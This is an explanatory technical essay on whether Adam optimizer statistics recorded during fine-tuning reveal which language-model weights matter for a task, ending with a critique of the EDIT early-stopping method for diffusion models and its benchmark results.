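# Can optimizer updates from fine-tuning show which weights of a language model matter for a task?

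## What is recorded when a model is fine-tuned, and what does it mean for a weight to matter?

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and its result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a vast general collection of text (pretraining) and then, usually, on a smaller collection that suits some purpose, such as solving mathematics problems (fine-tuning). A program called the optimizer adjusts the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps running statistics on every weight.

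Some researchers take those statistics to show which weights a task depends on. An update signature is any per-weight score computed from what the optimizer did during fine-tuning and interpreted in this way. But "depends on" can mean several things, and training may move a weight a long way even though removing it from the finished model would have little effect.

### How Adam turns gradients into steps

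Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over the training text. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. If the gradient is positive, lowering the weight should lower the loss. The optimizer computes gradients on a small random batch of examples, moves every weight slightly against its gradient, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps.

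Gradients from small batches are noisy, and their typical size varies a great deal from weight to weight. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, dealt with both problems by keeping two running averages for each weight. With gₜ for the gradient at step t, they are

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

The first moment m averages the gradient and keeps its sign. The second moment v averages the squared gradient, which removes the sign. With the values Kingma and Ba suggest, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects about the last ten steps and v about the last thousand.

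Both averages start at zero, so early in training they are too small. After one step m is only a tenth of the gradient, and v a thousandth of its square. Adam corrects for this bias by dividing:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

At the first step the division gives back exactly g and g², and after a few thousand steps it hardly changes anything. The optimizer then moves the weight θ:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

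Here η is the learning rate, 0.001 by default, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The normalized update, U, is the first moment divided by the square root of the second. If all of a weight's gradients were 100 times larger, the numerator and denominator would both be 100 times larger, so the step would stay the same. The size of U therefore depends more on how consistently the gradient kept its sign than on how large it was.

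Most fine-tuning today uses a variant, AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. It adds weight decay, a constant pull towards zero that stops weights from growing without limit. In the form that the documentation of PyTorch's *AdamW* gives (PyTorch is a standard software library for training), the step becomes

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ( m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λθₜ₋₁ )

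The decay term λθ is not divided by √v̂, so it shrinks every weight by the same fraction, whatever the weight's gradients have been. At PyTorch's defaults of η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, that fraction is one part in 100,000 per step. Over 1,000 steps, a weight that never received any gradient would still lose about 1% of its value, a change unrelated to the task.

### LoRA

In full fine-tuning, the optimizer may change every weight. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a method, now very common, that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they hold about 65,000 numbers. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero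 and the model's behaviour is unchanged when fine-tuning begins.

In a LoRA run, Adam keeps its averages only for the entries of A and B. No single entry of either matrix corresponds to a weight in the original matrix, because each entry of B affects a whole row of BA and each entry of A affects a whole column. A signature from the run therefore scores only the added matrices, and applying it to the model's own weights takes a further step that needs justification.

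### What one could save from a run

A training run passes through many more numbers than it leaves behind. Those that could serve as a per-weight score include the following.

| Quantity | How to compute it | What one has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| First moment, m | Running average of the gradient | Adam's state at the chosen step |
| Second moment, v | Running average of the squared gradient | Adam's state at the chosen step |
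| Normalized update, U | m divided by √v | Adam's state at the chosen step |
| Average of U | Sum of U over all steps, divided by their number | A running total during training |
| Weight change, Δ | Value after fine-tuning minus value before | Both sets of weights |
| Path length | Sum of the absolute sizes of all the weight's movements | A running total during training |
| Contribution to the fall in loss | Gradient times movement, summed over all steps, sign reversed | A running total during training |

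*EDIT* (Hsieh, Wang and Kung, 2025) averages U over a fine-tuning run to mark the weights used in reasoning, but defines U without the bias correction. At Kingma and Ba's default settings, this omission makes U more than six times larger at the tenth step and about a quarter larger at the thousandth, so early steps weigh more heavily in the average.

A weight's path length exceeds its net change when the weight reverses direction. A weight that rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.2 has a net change of 0.1 and a path length of 0.5. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) makes the same comparison for a whole model, dividing the straight-line distance from the starting point by the length of the path, so that a ratio of 1 means a straight path. For a single weight, a long path with little net change would suggest random drift. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories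 along training* (2024) reports a search for such weights in one network's training run, which found none because net change increased linearly with path length. A single run of one network is weak evidence about fine-tuning large language models, where net change and path length may well differ.

The last row of the table comes from *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017). If the steps are very small and each uses all the training data, the contributions of all the weights add up exactly to the total fall in loss. With noisy batches and ordinary step sizes, the sum is only approximate. The quantity in this row is the only one in the table that uses the loss directly, but it still describes how the model reached its final state, which may be a poor guide to how the trained model works.

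### Three senses of "matters"

Someone who says a weight matters for a task may mean that training changed its value. One can check this by comparing the weight before and after training, without experimenting on the model's behaviour.

A stronger claim is that the new behaviour depends on the change to the weight. The natural test is to reset the weight to its value before fine-tuning, leave the rest of the fine-tuned model alone, and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Grafting does the reverse by keeping the fine-tuned values of a chosen set of weights and resetting all the others.

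Saying that a weight matters may also mean that the finished model's output depends on it. Ablation tests this by removing the weight, for instance by setting it to zero, and checking how the output changes. A weight can be indispensable in this sense even if fine-tuning left it unchanged from pretraining.

These differ even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model computes (a + b)x, with a = 2 and b = 0, so it initially computes 2x, and we fine-tune it to compute 3x. With the loss ½((a + b)x − 3x)², both weights have the same gradient, (a + b − 3)x², at every step. Without weight decay, they rise by equal amounts until their sum is 3, so a finishes at 2.5 and b at 0.5.

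| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Value before fine-tuning | 2 | 0 |
| Value after fine-tuning | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight change, Δ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model's output if one resets this weight to its old value | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Model's output if one sets this weight to zero | 0.5x | 2.5x |
| Model's output if training had frozen this weight | 3x | 3x |

Every quantity in the earlier list is identical for the two weights, including their moments and updates at each step, their path lengths and their contributions to the fall in loss. Yet zeroing a leaves an error of 2.5x, which is five times the error from zeroing b and gives 25 times the squared loss. We therefore can't distinguish the two weights with any score that uses only these records. We also need the values of the weights themselves, or we need to test what happens when each is removed.

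The rows for resetting and freezing also differ, because "needs the change" can mean two things. The finished model depends on both changes, since resetting either weight brings back half of the original error. But the task could have been learned without changing both. If a had been frozen, b would have risen to 1, which would have been enough on its own, and if b had been frozen, a would have risen to 3. So a reset experiment can show that a change carries part of the new behaviour in this particular model, but not that the behaviour had to be learned in that weight.

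Weight decay makes the changes in a and b slightly unequal. Their gradient steps are still equal, but decay shrinks the gap between the two weights by one part in 100,000 per step at PyTorch's defaults. After 1,000 steps the weights are about 2.49 and 0.51. Ranking by weight change now puts b slightly ahead of a, even though removing a does far more damage.

Real models have something like this split between large old weights and small adaptable ones. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model BERT-base to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and a large image model to classify pictures. In both, large gradients tended to fall on small weights, except in the final classification layer. The pattern was stronger in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the large weights hold features from pretraining,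 which is plausible, though a correlation between gradient size and weight size doesn't establish it. They also built an optimizer that updates only small weights, which is close to freezing a and training only b. It generalized better than several other memory-saving optimizers while leaving most of the large weights untouched.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*. They used two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights each, a mathematics specialist and a general assistant, and compared them channel by channel. A channel is a single output of a weight matrix, produced by one row of weights. They selected the 1% of channels whose weights differed most between the two models, and the 1% whose outputs differed most when both models were given the same text. The two selections shared between 3.8%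 and 5.6% of their channels, depending on the subject and language of the text, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

The weights that moved most are only weakly related to the places where the models behaved most differently. A channel's output can change because something earlier in the network changed, even if its own row of weights did not, and comparing outputs does not test what happens when a channel is removed. The two models were also trained separately from the same starting model, so the difference between their weights mixes the effects of two training histories. For these reasons, I would not use the overlap to measure how poorly weight change tracks a model's reliance on its weights, but it is a reason not to assume that the two are interchangeable.

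### Why anyone wants such a map

What it means for a weight to matter depends on the use. Pruning makes a model smaller by setting weights to zero, so a weight matters if the finished model relies on it. Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one, so the changes that matter are those that produce each model's skill. In continual training, where a model learns one task after another, developers want to protect the weights it still needs for earlier tasks. Unlearning aims to remove some knowledge or behaviour without harming the rest, which requires knowing both which weights hold the unwanted part and what else depends on them. An auditor may want to find out what a round of fine-tuning did to a model. Hsieh and colleagues wanted to reduce the compute needed for inference, so they used their averaged updates to decide when a model could stop computing.

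Optimizer records are attractive for all of this because training already produces them. The usual alternative for pruning and merging is the Fisher diagonal, the average squared gradient of the model's log-likelihood for each weight, which must be computed separately after training. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) reports that this computation took from 2.5 seconds to more than 14 hours across six applications, whereas loading Adam's saved v took less than a second. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) likewise uses v as a substitute that needs no extra computation when choosing and combining weights for a merge.

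Only the values that the optimizer already stores can be used without extra memory. A total over the whole run has to be stored separately. *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization* (Moayedikia and Troncoso, 2025) accumulates importance scores during training for later use in merging, and reports using about 30% more memory than AdamW. Some newer optimizers, such as Lion and Muon, also store less than AdamW because they keep no second moment, as *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out.

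Developers rarely release these records, which is the larger practical obstacle. Li and colleagues note that sharing optimizer states is not common practice, and Hsieh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method. Size is part of the reason. A standard Adam checkpoint takes 12 bytes per weight, four each for the weight, m and v. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues put the total at 84 GiB for a model with 7 billion weights. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a full training checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the model in its usual 16-bit form. Size is less of a problem with LoRA. Hu and colleagues used it to cut the checkpoint for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 350 GB to 35 MB, and Adam's averages for so few numbers would add little.

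For most published models, an outsider can compute only the weight change, and only if the developer also released the weights from before fine-tuning. The moments and the totals over the run are available only to whoever trained the model, if they kept them.

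## What does the size of an Adam update measure?

Adam divides out the scale of a weight's gradients, so a weight can have a large normalized update U without mattering much for the task. Two extreme cases, a perfectly steady gradient and pure noise, help clarify what a large U means.

### Steady gradients and pure noise

Suppose β₁ = 0.9, ε is negligible, and the run is long enough for the bias corrections to have faded. If a weight's gradient is c at every step, the first moment is c and the second is c². U is then c/√c², which is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of c, so the weight moves by one full learning rate per step.

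Now suppose the gradient is a fresh random draw at each step, with mean zero and variance σ². The second moment settles near σ². The first moment is a sum of past gradients multiplied by 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. For independent draws, the variance of such a sum is σ² times the sum of the squared multipliers:

0.1² × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) × σ² = (0.01/0.19)σ² = (0.1/1.9)σ²

The typical size of U (its root mean square) is therefore √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23. A weight whose gradient is pure noise still takes steps almost a quarter as large as those of a weight with a constant gradient.

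Those steps mostly cancel over time. Each gradient enters the first moment with multipliers that add up to 1 over the following steps, so the average of m over K steps is nearly the plain average of K gradients, whose typical size is σ/√K. The average of U therefore shrinks like 1/√K, to about 0.03 at 1,000 steps. Consecutive values of U share most of their gradients, so they cancel less than independent values would, and dividing 0.23 by √1,000 gives a figure that is too small, 0.007.

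Most weights fall somewhere between the two limits. Su Jianlin (2025), in *Why is Adam's Update RMS 0.2?*, derived an approximation for these cases. Let r be the size of a gradient's mean divided by its standard deviation. Then

U² ≈ (r² + 0.053) / (r² + 1)

and the average of U over a long run has a size of about r/√(r² + 1). If the noise follows a normal distribution, the numbers come out as follows.

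| r | Share of batches in which the gradient has its usual sign | Typical size of U at one step | Size of the average of U over a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Real training is close to the noisy end. Su reports that the typical size of Adam's update stayed between 0.2 and 0.3 after learning-rate warmup in language models of different sizes. *AdaMuon* (2025) likewise takes 0.2 as Adam's usual value. Even at 0.3, the formula gives an r of only about 0.2, with more than half of the mean squared update coming from noise. These figures describe whole models in general training, so fine-tuning may differ, and a minority of weights may have much steadier gradients. Still, for most weights, a single U saved at the last step is probably mostly noise, and the average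 over the run is much better evidence.

The average also has a noise floor. In a model with 7 billion weights, a mask of the top 1% contains 70 million weights, whether or not any of them matter for the task. If every weight had received pure noise for 1,000 steps, those 70 million would still have averages with an absolute value above about 0.08.

### Equal updates with unequal effects

If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.000001, and ε is at its default of 10⁻⁸, their Adam updates are 1.00 and 0.99 before multiplying by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, each weight moves by about 0.01 over 1,000 steps.

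When a weight moves a small amount, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the movement. The first weight's movement therefore lowers the loss by about 0.01, and the second's lowers it by about 0.00000001. The first effect is a million times larger, although the two weights' scores differ by only 1%.

Noise can even make U rank weights in the opposite order to how much their movement lowers the loss. Suppose a third weight has a gradient that averages 1 but varies between batches with a standard deviation of 3. Its average U is about 0.32, far below that of the weight with the tiny steady gradient, although its movement lowers the loss more than 300,000 times as much. Multiplying each update by the gradient would account for the gradient's size, but it would produce a different score, essentially the contribution to the fall in loss described earlier.

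Kingma and Ba pointed out that multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a constant leaves U unchanged. But U can change when the gradients change size during a run, because it compares the weight's recent gradients with its earlier ones. If a gradient that has long been steady suddenly becomes ten times smaller, m adjusts within a few dozen steps, while v at β₂ = 0.999 still mostly reflects the old size. A hundred steps after the drop, U is only about 0.1, even though the gradient has never changed sign.

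U can also exceed 1. *Remark #2* (nor, 2026) corrects the bounds that Kingma and Ba gave for the step size. Under the corrected formula, U can reach about 7.3 at the default settings if a gradient keeps its sign and grows by 11% at every step. This case is artificial, but it means that 1 is not the upper limit of U for perfectly consistent gradients.

### Adam as a sign-following method

If size drops out of U, what remains is a direction and a degree of consistency. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, wrote Adam's update in just this way:

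m/√v = sign(m) × 1/√(1 + (v − m²)/m²)

The fraction (v − m²)/m² estimates the gradient's variance relative to its squared mean. The sign of m determines the step's direction, and the relative variance determines its size.

They also asked how long a step should be when only the sign of a noisy gradient is known. The step is closest on average to the true sign when the observed sign is multiplied by 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the probability that the observed sign is right. This multiplier is 0 when the sign is equally likely to be right or wrong, and 1 when it is certain to be right. For normally distributed noise, the multiplier in Adam's formula is close to this optimum. At r = 1, the sign is right 84% of the time, so the best multiplier is 0.68, and Adam's formula gives 0.71. The match is approximate, partly because Adam applies the multiplier to the sign of the running average instead of the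 latest gradient.

U is strongest as evidence in a case like this. An average of 0.3 over 1,000 steps is more than nine times the typical noise of 0.03, and chance is a very poor explanation for it, even among billions of weights. Moving that weight in the same direction would have lowered the loss in batch after batch. U is therefore useful for checking whether the training text consistently pushed a weight in one direction, but it doesn't show how much the change helped.

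Balles and Hennig tested which of the two parts matters for training by comparing Adam with methods that kept only one of them, on three image tasks and a small language model. On the image tasks, the results grouped by whether a method used signs, and Adam performed much like plain sign descent with momentum, which moves every weight by the same amount. The language model did not follow this grouping, and the methods that did not use signs did better on it.

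In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on two image tasks and three language tasks, including fine-tuning a language model to answer questions. They compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. To remove sampling noise, they increased the batch size until each batch held nearly the entire dataset. Adam's advantage on the language tasks remained or grew. Sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam at full batch, but did poorly with small batches.

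The two limits help explain this pattern. Without noise, any gradient that changes slowly gives a U near 1 or −1, so Adam behaves almost like sign descent. With small batches, Adam shortens steps whose direction is uncertain, which sign descent cannot do.

U therefore also depends on batch size. Averaging over 64 times as many examples cuts the noise by a factor of 8. For a weight with r = 0.1, this raises r to 0.8 and the average U from 0.10 to 0.62, although neither the model nor the data has changed. At very large batches, nearly all weights approach the same score, so ranking them by U becomes meaningless.

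Orvieto and Gower (2025) revisited the comparison on language models in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, with careful tuning of the simpler methods. Sign descent with momentum closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but trained about 25% slower than Adam. Most of Adam's benefit in these experiments therefore did not require step sizes that vary between weights. The slower training suggests that this variation helps the optimizer, but not necessarily that it shows which weights matter for a task.

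### What the training settings do to U

Because of the constant ε, an Adam update still depends slightly on the gradient's absolute size. For a steady gradient g, the step is g/(|g| + ε), so a gradient equal to ε scores one half and much smaller gradients score almost zero. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), Meta's Llama 2 used ε = 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the usual default, while other projects have used values as small as 10⁻¹⁰ and even 10⁻¹⁸. With Llama 2's setting, a weight with a gradient of 0.000001 would score 0.09 instead of the 0.99 it would score with the default. Two runs with identical gradients but different values of ε could therefore differ in whether that weight ranks in the top few percent.

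Gradient clipping, a common safeguard against unusually large steps, shrinks the whole gradient when its overall length, taken across all weights, exceeds a limit. If clipping shrank every batch's gradient by the same factor, the factor would cancel in U. In practice it shrinks some more than others, and as nor observes, this changes what both moments mean. A weight that gets its signal mainly from a few unusual batches may lose much of that signal. Its score also depends on the gradients of all the other weights, which help determine when clipping happens.

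U can depend on how the optimizer applies weight decay. AdamW subtracts the decay separately, so it never enters m, v or U. The older form, which *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) sets out alongside AdamW, adds λθ to the gradient before Adam computes its averages. Suppose a weight has a value of 0.02 and receives no gradient from the data. Under AdamW, its U would be zero. With λ = 0.01, the older form gives it a gradient of 0.0002 at every step. This gradient is steady and far above the default ε, so U is close to 1, and a weight the task never used gets nearly the highest possible score for consistency.

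By contrast, U excludes the learning rate in both versions. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the run, the last tenth of the steps contributes 10% of the average of U for a weight with constant U, but only 1% of the distance the weight travels. Averaging U and measuring the weight change can therefore rank weights differently, even without weight decay. Averaging also gives low scores to weights that learn quickly, because updates shrink near an optimum. Kingma and Ba present this shrinking as an advantage, which it is for training, but a weight that reaches a good value in 50 steps and then receives only noise will have a low average over 1,000 steps.

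The size of an update is also harder to interpret for rare words. A language model stores a row of weights, called an embedding, for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. If the input embeddings are separate from the output layer, a row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the batch.

Suppose a token appears for the first time late in a long run. At that step, U is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. Kingma and Ba describe this case as the most severe sparsity. The first moment then fades over the next few dozen steps while the second barely changes, so the row keeps changing after the step in which the token appeared. That one appearance moves each affected weight by a total of about 32 times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, a common setting for large language models, the total would be about 6 times the learning rate.

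If a token appears regularly, in a share p of the batches, and always produces the same gradient, its average gradient is p times that value and its average squared gradient is p times the value's square, so U averages about √p. A token in 1% of batches therefore scores 0.10 even though its gradient is always the same. A weight that gets a gradient in every batch, but with the right sign only 54% of the time, has the same score. In embedding matrices, U therefore depends on both how consistent a token's gradient is and how often the token appears.

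Kalra, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) found in *When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?* that the second moments in embedding matrices differ so much between tokens that each token needs its own effective learning rate. This seems to be part of why Adam works well on text. Milligan (2025) identifies very uneven token frequencies in *What does the Adam optimizer actually adapt to?* as a feature of language modelling that makes gradient descent fail but does not affect Adam.

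### Why Adam depends on the coordinate system

Adam's path through the possible models depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike SGD's, because Adam divides each coordinate's gradient by a measure of that coordinate's past gradients. An example with two weights shows the consequence.

The relative sizes of Adam's updates to different weights depend on the coordinates used to describe the model, even when the model, data and loss stay the same. Suppose weights a and b have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01. Adam moves both by one learning rate per step, so a map based on U shows them as equal. The same model can be described with the coordinates p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2, which turns the axes by 45 degrees. The gradients for p and q are about 0.71 and 0.70, and Adam again moves both by one learning rate. In the original coordinates, this step moves a by 1.41 learning rates and leaves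 b unchanged. SGD would move weight a 100 times as far as b in either coordinate system.

In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) ran this test on real networks. They rotated the gradients, let Adam compute its step, and rotated the step back. Random rotations of all the weights together slowed training by 16% for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and by 96% for an image transformer. Adam therefore works better in the ordinary coordinates than in random ones, which gives some support to maps of individual weights.

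But GPT-2 trained faster than in its ordinary coordinates when Maes and colleagues chose the rotation from the structure of each layer's gradients. Random rotations among the weights leading into the same neuron did no significant harm in any of their settings, and slightly helped GPT-2. These rotations change how Adam divides its movement among a neuron's weights. Since training went as well without the usual division, it would be unwise to read much into which weight within a neuron has the largest U.

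The coordinates can affect the finished model as well as the speed of training. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane. On the original data, Adam produced a bent boundary close to the best possible one. After they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, Adam produced a straight boundary that was worse than the one from gradient descent. The setting is deliberately simple. Their proof covers sign descent, and their experiments show that Adam behaves similarly.

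Larger models show traces of the same dependence. The layers of a transformer, the usual design for language models, pass information through a list of numbers called the residual stream. Researchers had found positions in this list with values up to 20 times larger than any other. This was unexpected because, in theory, one could rotate the list and adjust the neighbouring weight matrices without changing what the model computes, so no position should be special.

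*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated the cause of these extreme values in a model with 200 million weights. The values remained when the researchers replaced the model's normalization step with one that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The researchers then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, which counts against number precision as the cause. The extreme values disappeared from the residual stream, but when all layers shared one rotation, the values reappeared in the coordinates where the layers did their computing. These results left Adam as the most likely cause, though the researchers did not reach a firm conclusion.

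In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-weight model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for normally distributed values and rises when a few values are extreme. It went above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. This is direct evidence for the explanation that Elhage and colleagues had reached by elimination. Caples and Neuhaus call the result conclusive, which seems too strong for one small model, especially since SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

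An extreme position that Adam created is still part of the finished model, and removing it may do damage. But the pattern of extreme positions shouldn't be treated as a property of the task, because measurements of U could change with even a mild change to the optimizer. Kalra and colleagues built a version of Adam that replaces most individual second moments with averages shared across parts of a layer. During general training of a GPT-style model with about 124 million weights, it matched Adam's performance while storing 98% fewer second moments. Weights that share a second moment also share a divisor, so the differences in size between their gradients no longer cancel. Two optimizers can therefore train equally good models but produce updates that rank the same weights differently.

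## What did a 2025 study that used averaged Adam updates as a map of reasoning weights show?

Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reasoning problems and treated the averaged Adam updates as a map of the weights that reasoning depends on. Their method, EDIT, stops the model's work on an answer once its activations have settled relative to that map. This cut the number of computing steps by 11.8% to 68.3%, usually with no loss of accuracy.

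EDIT works on diffusion language models, which start with an answer of only masked (blank) positions and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily left to right. At each step, the model predicts a token for every masked position. In the standard procedure from *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), it then keeps its most confident predictions and masks the others again.

### From Adam updates to a stopping rule

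Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, using LoRA on the query, key and value matrices of every layer. (These matrices control how each token draws on the others.) For each B matrix, with 4,096 rows and 128 columns, they averaged U over all fine-tuning steps to get Ū. They then reduced each row to its length:

uₚ = √(Ūₚ₁² + Ūₚ₂² + … + Ūₚ,₁₂₈²)

The vector u has one number for each of the matrix's 4,096 outputs, and a high number is supposed to mark an output that matters for reasoning. The stopping rule uses only the u from the last layer's query matrix, and this vector takes up about 16 KB.

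The model writes its answer in blocks. At each step within a block, EDIT does the following with the tokens already visible.

1. For each visible token s, it computes the cosine similarity cₛ between u and the token's activation, which is the output of B for that token. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.
2. It applies a softmax, which turns the cosines into positive shares that add up to 1: P(s) = exp(cₛ/τ) / Σ exp(cᵢ/τ). The temperature τ is 1 in all the experiments.
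3. It computes the KL divergence between the current shares and those from the previous step, D = Σ P(s) log(P(s)/P′(s)), using only tokens visible at both steps. D is zero if the shares have not changed.
4. If D stays below a threshold δ for Ω steps in a row, it ends the block.

The cosine is an odd choice for this purpose, because the entries of u are lengths and so are never negative, whereas activations can have either sign. If u marks two outputs equally, as (1, 1), then activations of (5, 5), (5, −5) and (−5, −5) use those outputs equally strongly, but their cosines with u are 1, 0 and −1. The score therefore reflects whether the marked outputs are positive on balance, not how active they are. Hsieh and colleagues also propose a version that replaces u with a few main directions of Ū and measures how much of the activation lies along them. This version would avoid the problem, but they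 give no accuracy figures for it.

The rule also uses only tokens that are already unmasked, which diffusion models typically don't revise, as *LESS Is More* (2026) points out. The activations of these tokens still change as new text appears around them, so they carry some information about the rest of the answer. But the masked positions, where the answer can still change, affect EDIT's signal only indirectly.

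### What the experiments found

The fine-tuning data was s1, a set of 1,000 reasoning questions with worked solutions. Hsieh and colleagues tested the model on five benchmarks: Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic on given numbers), Sudoku, MATH500 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science with four answer options). They used answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, which take 64, 128 and 256 steps in a full run, and averaged accuracy over three random seeds.

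The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy in percent, first for the full run and then with EDIT. The share of steps saved is in brackets.

| Benchmark | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 19.5 → 28.9 (36.9%) | 20.7 → 31.6 (68.3%) | 20.3 → 27.7 (47.9%) |
| Sudoku | 11.4 → 16.1 (40.2%) | 8.2 → 11.3 (41.5%) | 5.0 → 7.6 (36.2%) |
| MATH500 | 26.2 → 27.4 (40.5%) | 30.4 → 32.8 (36.0%) | 35.4 → 36.6 (23.0%) |
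| GSM8K | 69.8 → 67.3 (33.1%) | 77.0 → 77.6 (19.2%) | 81.2 → 76.2 (11.8%) |
| GPQA | 23.0 → 25.5 (37.0%) | 20.5 → 27.7 (36.5%) | 26.3 → 26.1 (24.2%) |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 settings, and the average gain over all 15 was 3 points. Most of the average gain came from Countdown, where accuracy rose by 10.9 points at 256 tokens with fewer than a third of the usual steps.

All nine Countdown scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 256. Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a Countdown test of that size with the same model in *d1*, so the best gain is probably 28 extra questions, from 53 to 81. The standard error of that gain is about 4 percentage points if we treat the two scores as independent, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The three seeds add little evidence, because if their runs had scored differently, the averages would usually have fallen between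 whole numbers of correct answers.

The full-run baseline is less stable than it looks in the table. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same questions, the model scored 14.5% on Countdown at 256 tokens and 23.8% at 512, compared with 20.7% and 20.3% in the EDIT experiments. Differences between fine-tuning runs or evaluation set-ups can evidently change these scores by several points.

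The GPQA results are weak evidence because they are all close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The 7.2-point gain at 256 tokens only returns the model to its accuracy before fine-tuning, 27.9%. Hsieh and colleagues also compare subjects and find the largest improvements in molecular biology and astrophysics, which they attribute to more structured reasoning in those fields. I would not put much weight on these differences when overall accuracy is at the level of guessing.

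EDIT failed most clearly on GSM8K at 512 tokens, where it saved the fewest steps and lost 5 points. Hsieh and colleagues explain that long chains of reasoning often stabilize before they are complete. That seems plausible, but it is a problem for the idea behind the method, because a stable signal then doesn't show that the model has finished reasoning.

### Why stopping early can raise accuracy

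Hsieh and colleagues suggest that less computation can give better answers because late steps can overwrite a correct answer. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, found direct evidence of this overwriting in a LLaDA-8B model that had not been fine-tuned on reasoning. They checked the model's provisional answer at every step, including its predictions for positions it then masked again. On Countdown at 256 tokens, the final answer was right for 21.5% of questions, but a right answer appeared at some step for 27.7%. On GSM8K at 128 tokens, the figures were 68.5% and 80.5%.

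Some of this loss can be recovered without any information from training. Wang and colleagues took a vote among the provisional answers, giving later ones more weight, and raised the Countdown score from 21.5% to 23.4%. EDIT's gain is much larger, and its score of 31.6% is above even the 27.7%. That is possible because the two models differ and because ending one block early changes the text on which the next block builds. Still, one might expect stopping early to improve the Countdown score even if u marked the wrong weights.

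### How sensitive is the rule?

Whether the map affects the stopping time depends on how far the cosines must move to push D over the threshold. Suppose token s's cosine changes by dₛ from one step to the next. At τ = 1, its share is multiplied by exp(dₛ) and all the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. This gives

D = (average of d under the new shares) − log(average of exp(d) under the old shares)

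For small changes, the first term is about mean(d) + Var(d) and the second about mean(d) + ½Var(d), so

D ≈ ½Var(d)

D is therefore zero if all the cosines rise by the same amount. D exceeds a threshold of 0.05 only when the variance of the changes is above 0.1, which means a standard deviation above about 0.3. That is large for one step, given that cosines range from −1 to 1.

A change in only one token has to be even larger to exceed the threshold. If 16 visible tokens start with equal cosines, one token's cosine would have to rise by about 1.0 while the others stay the same. So the rule could easily miss a change in the single token that holds the answer.

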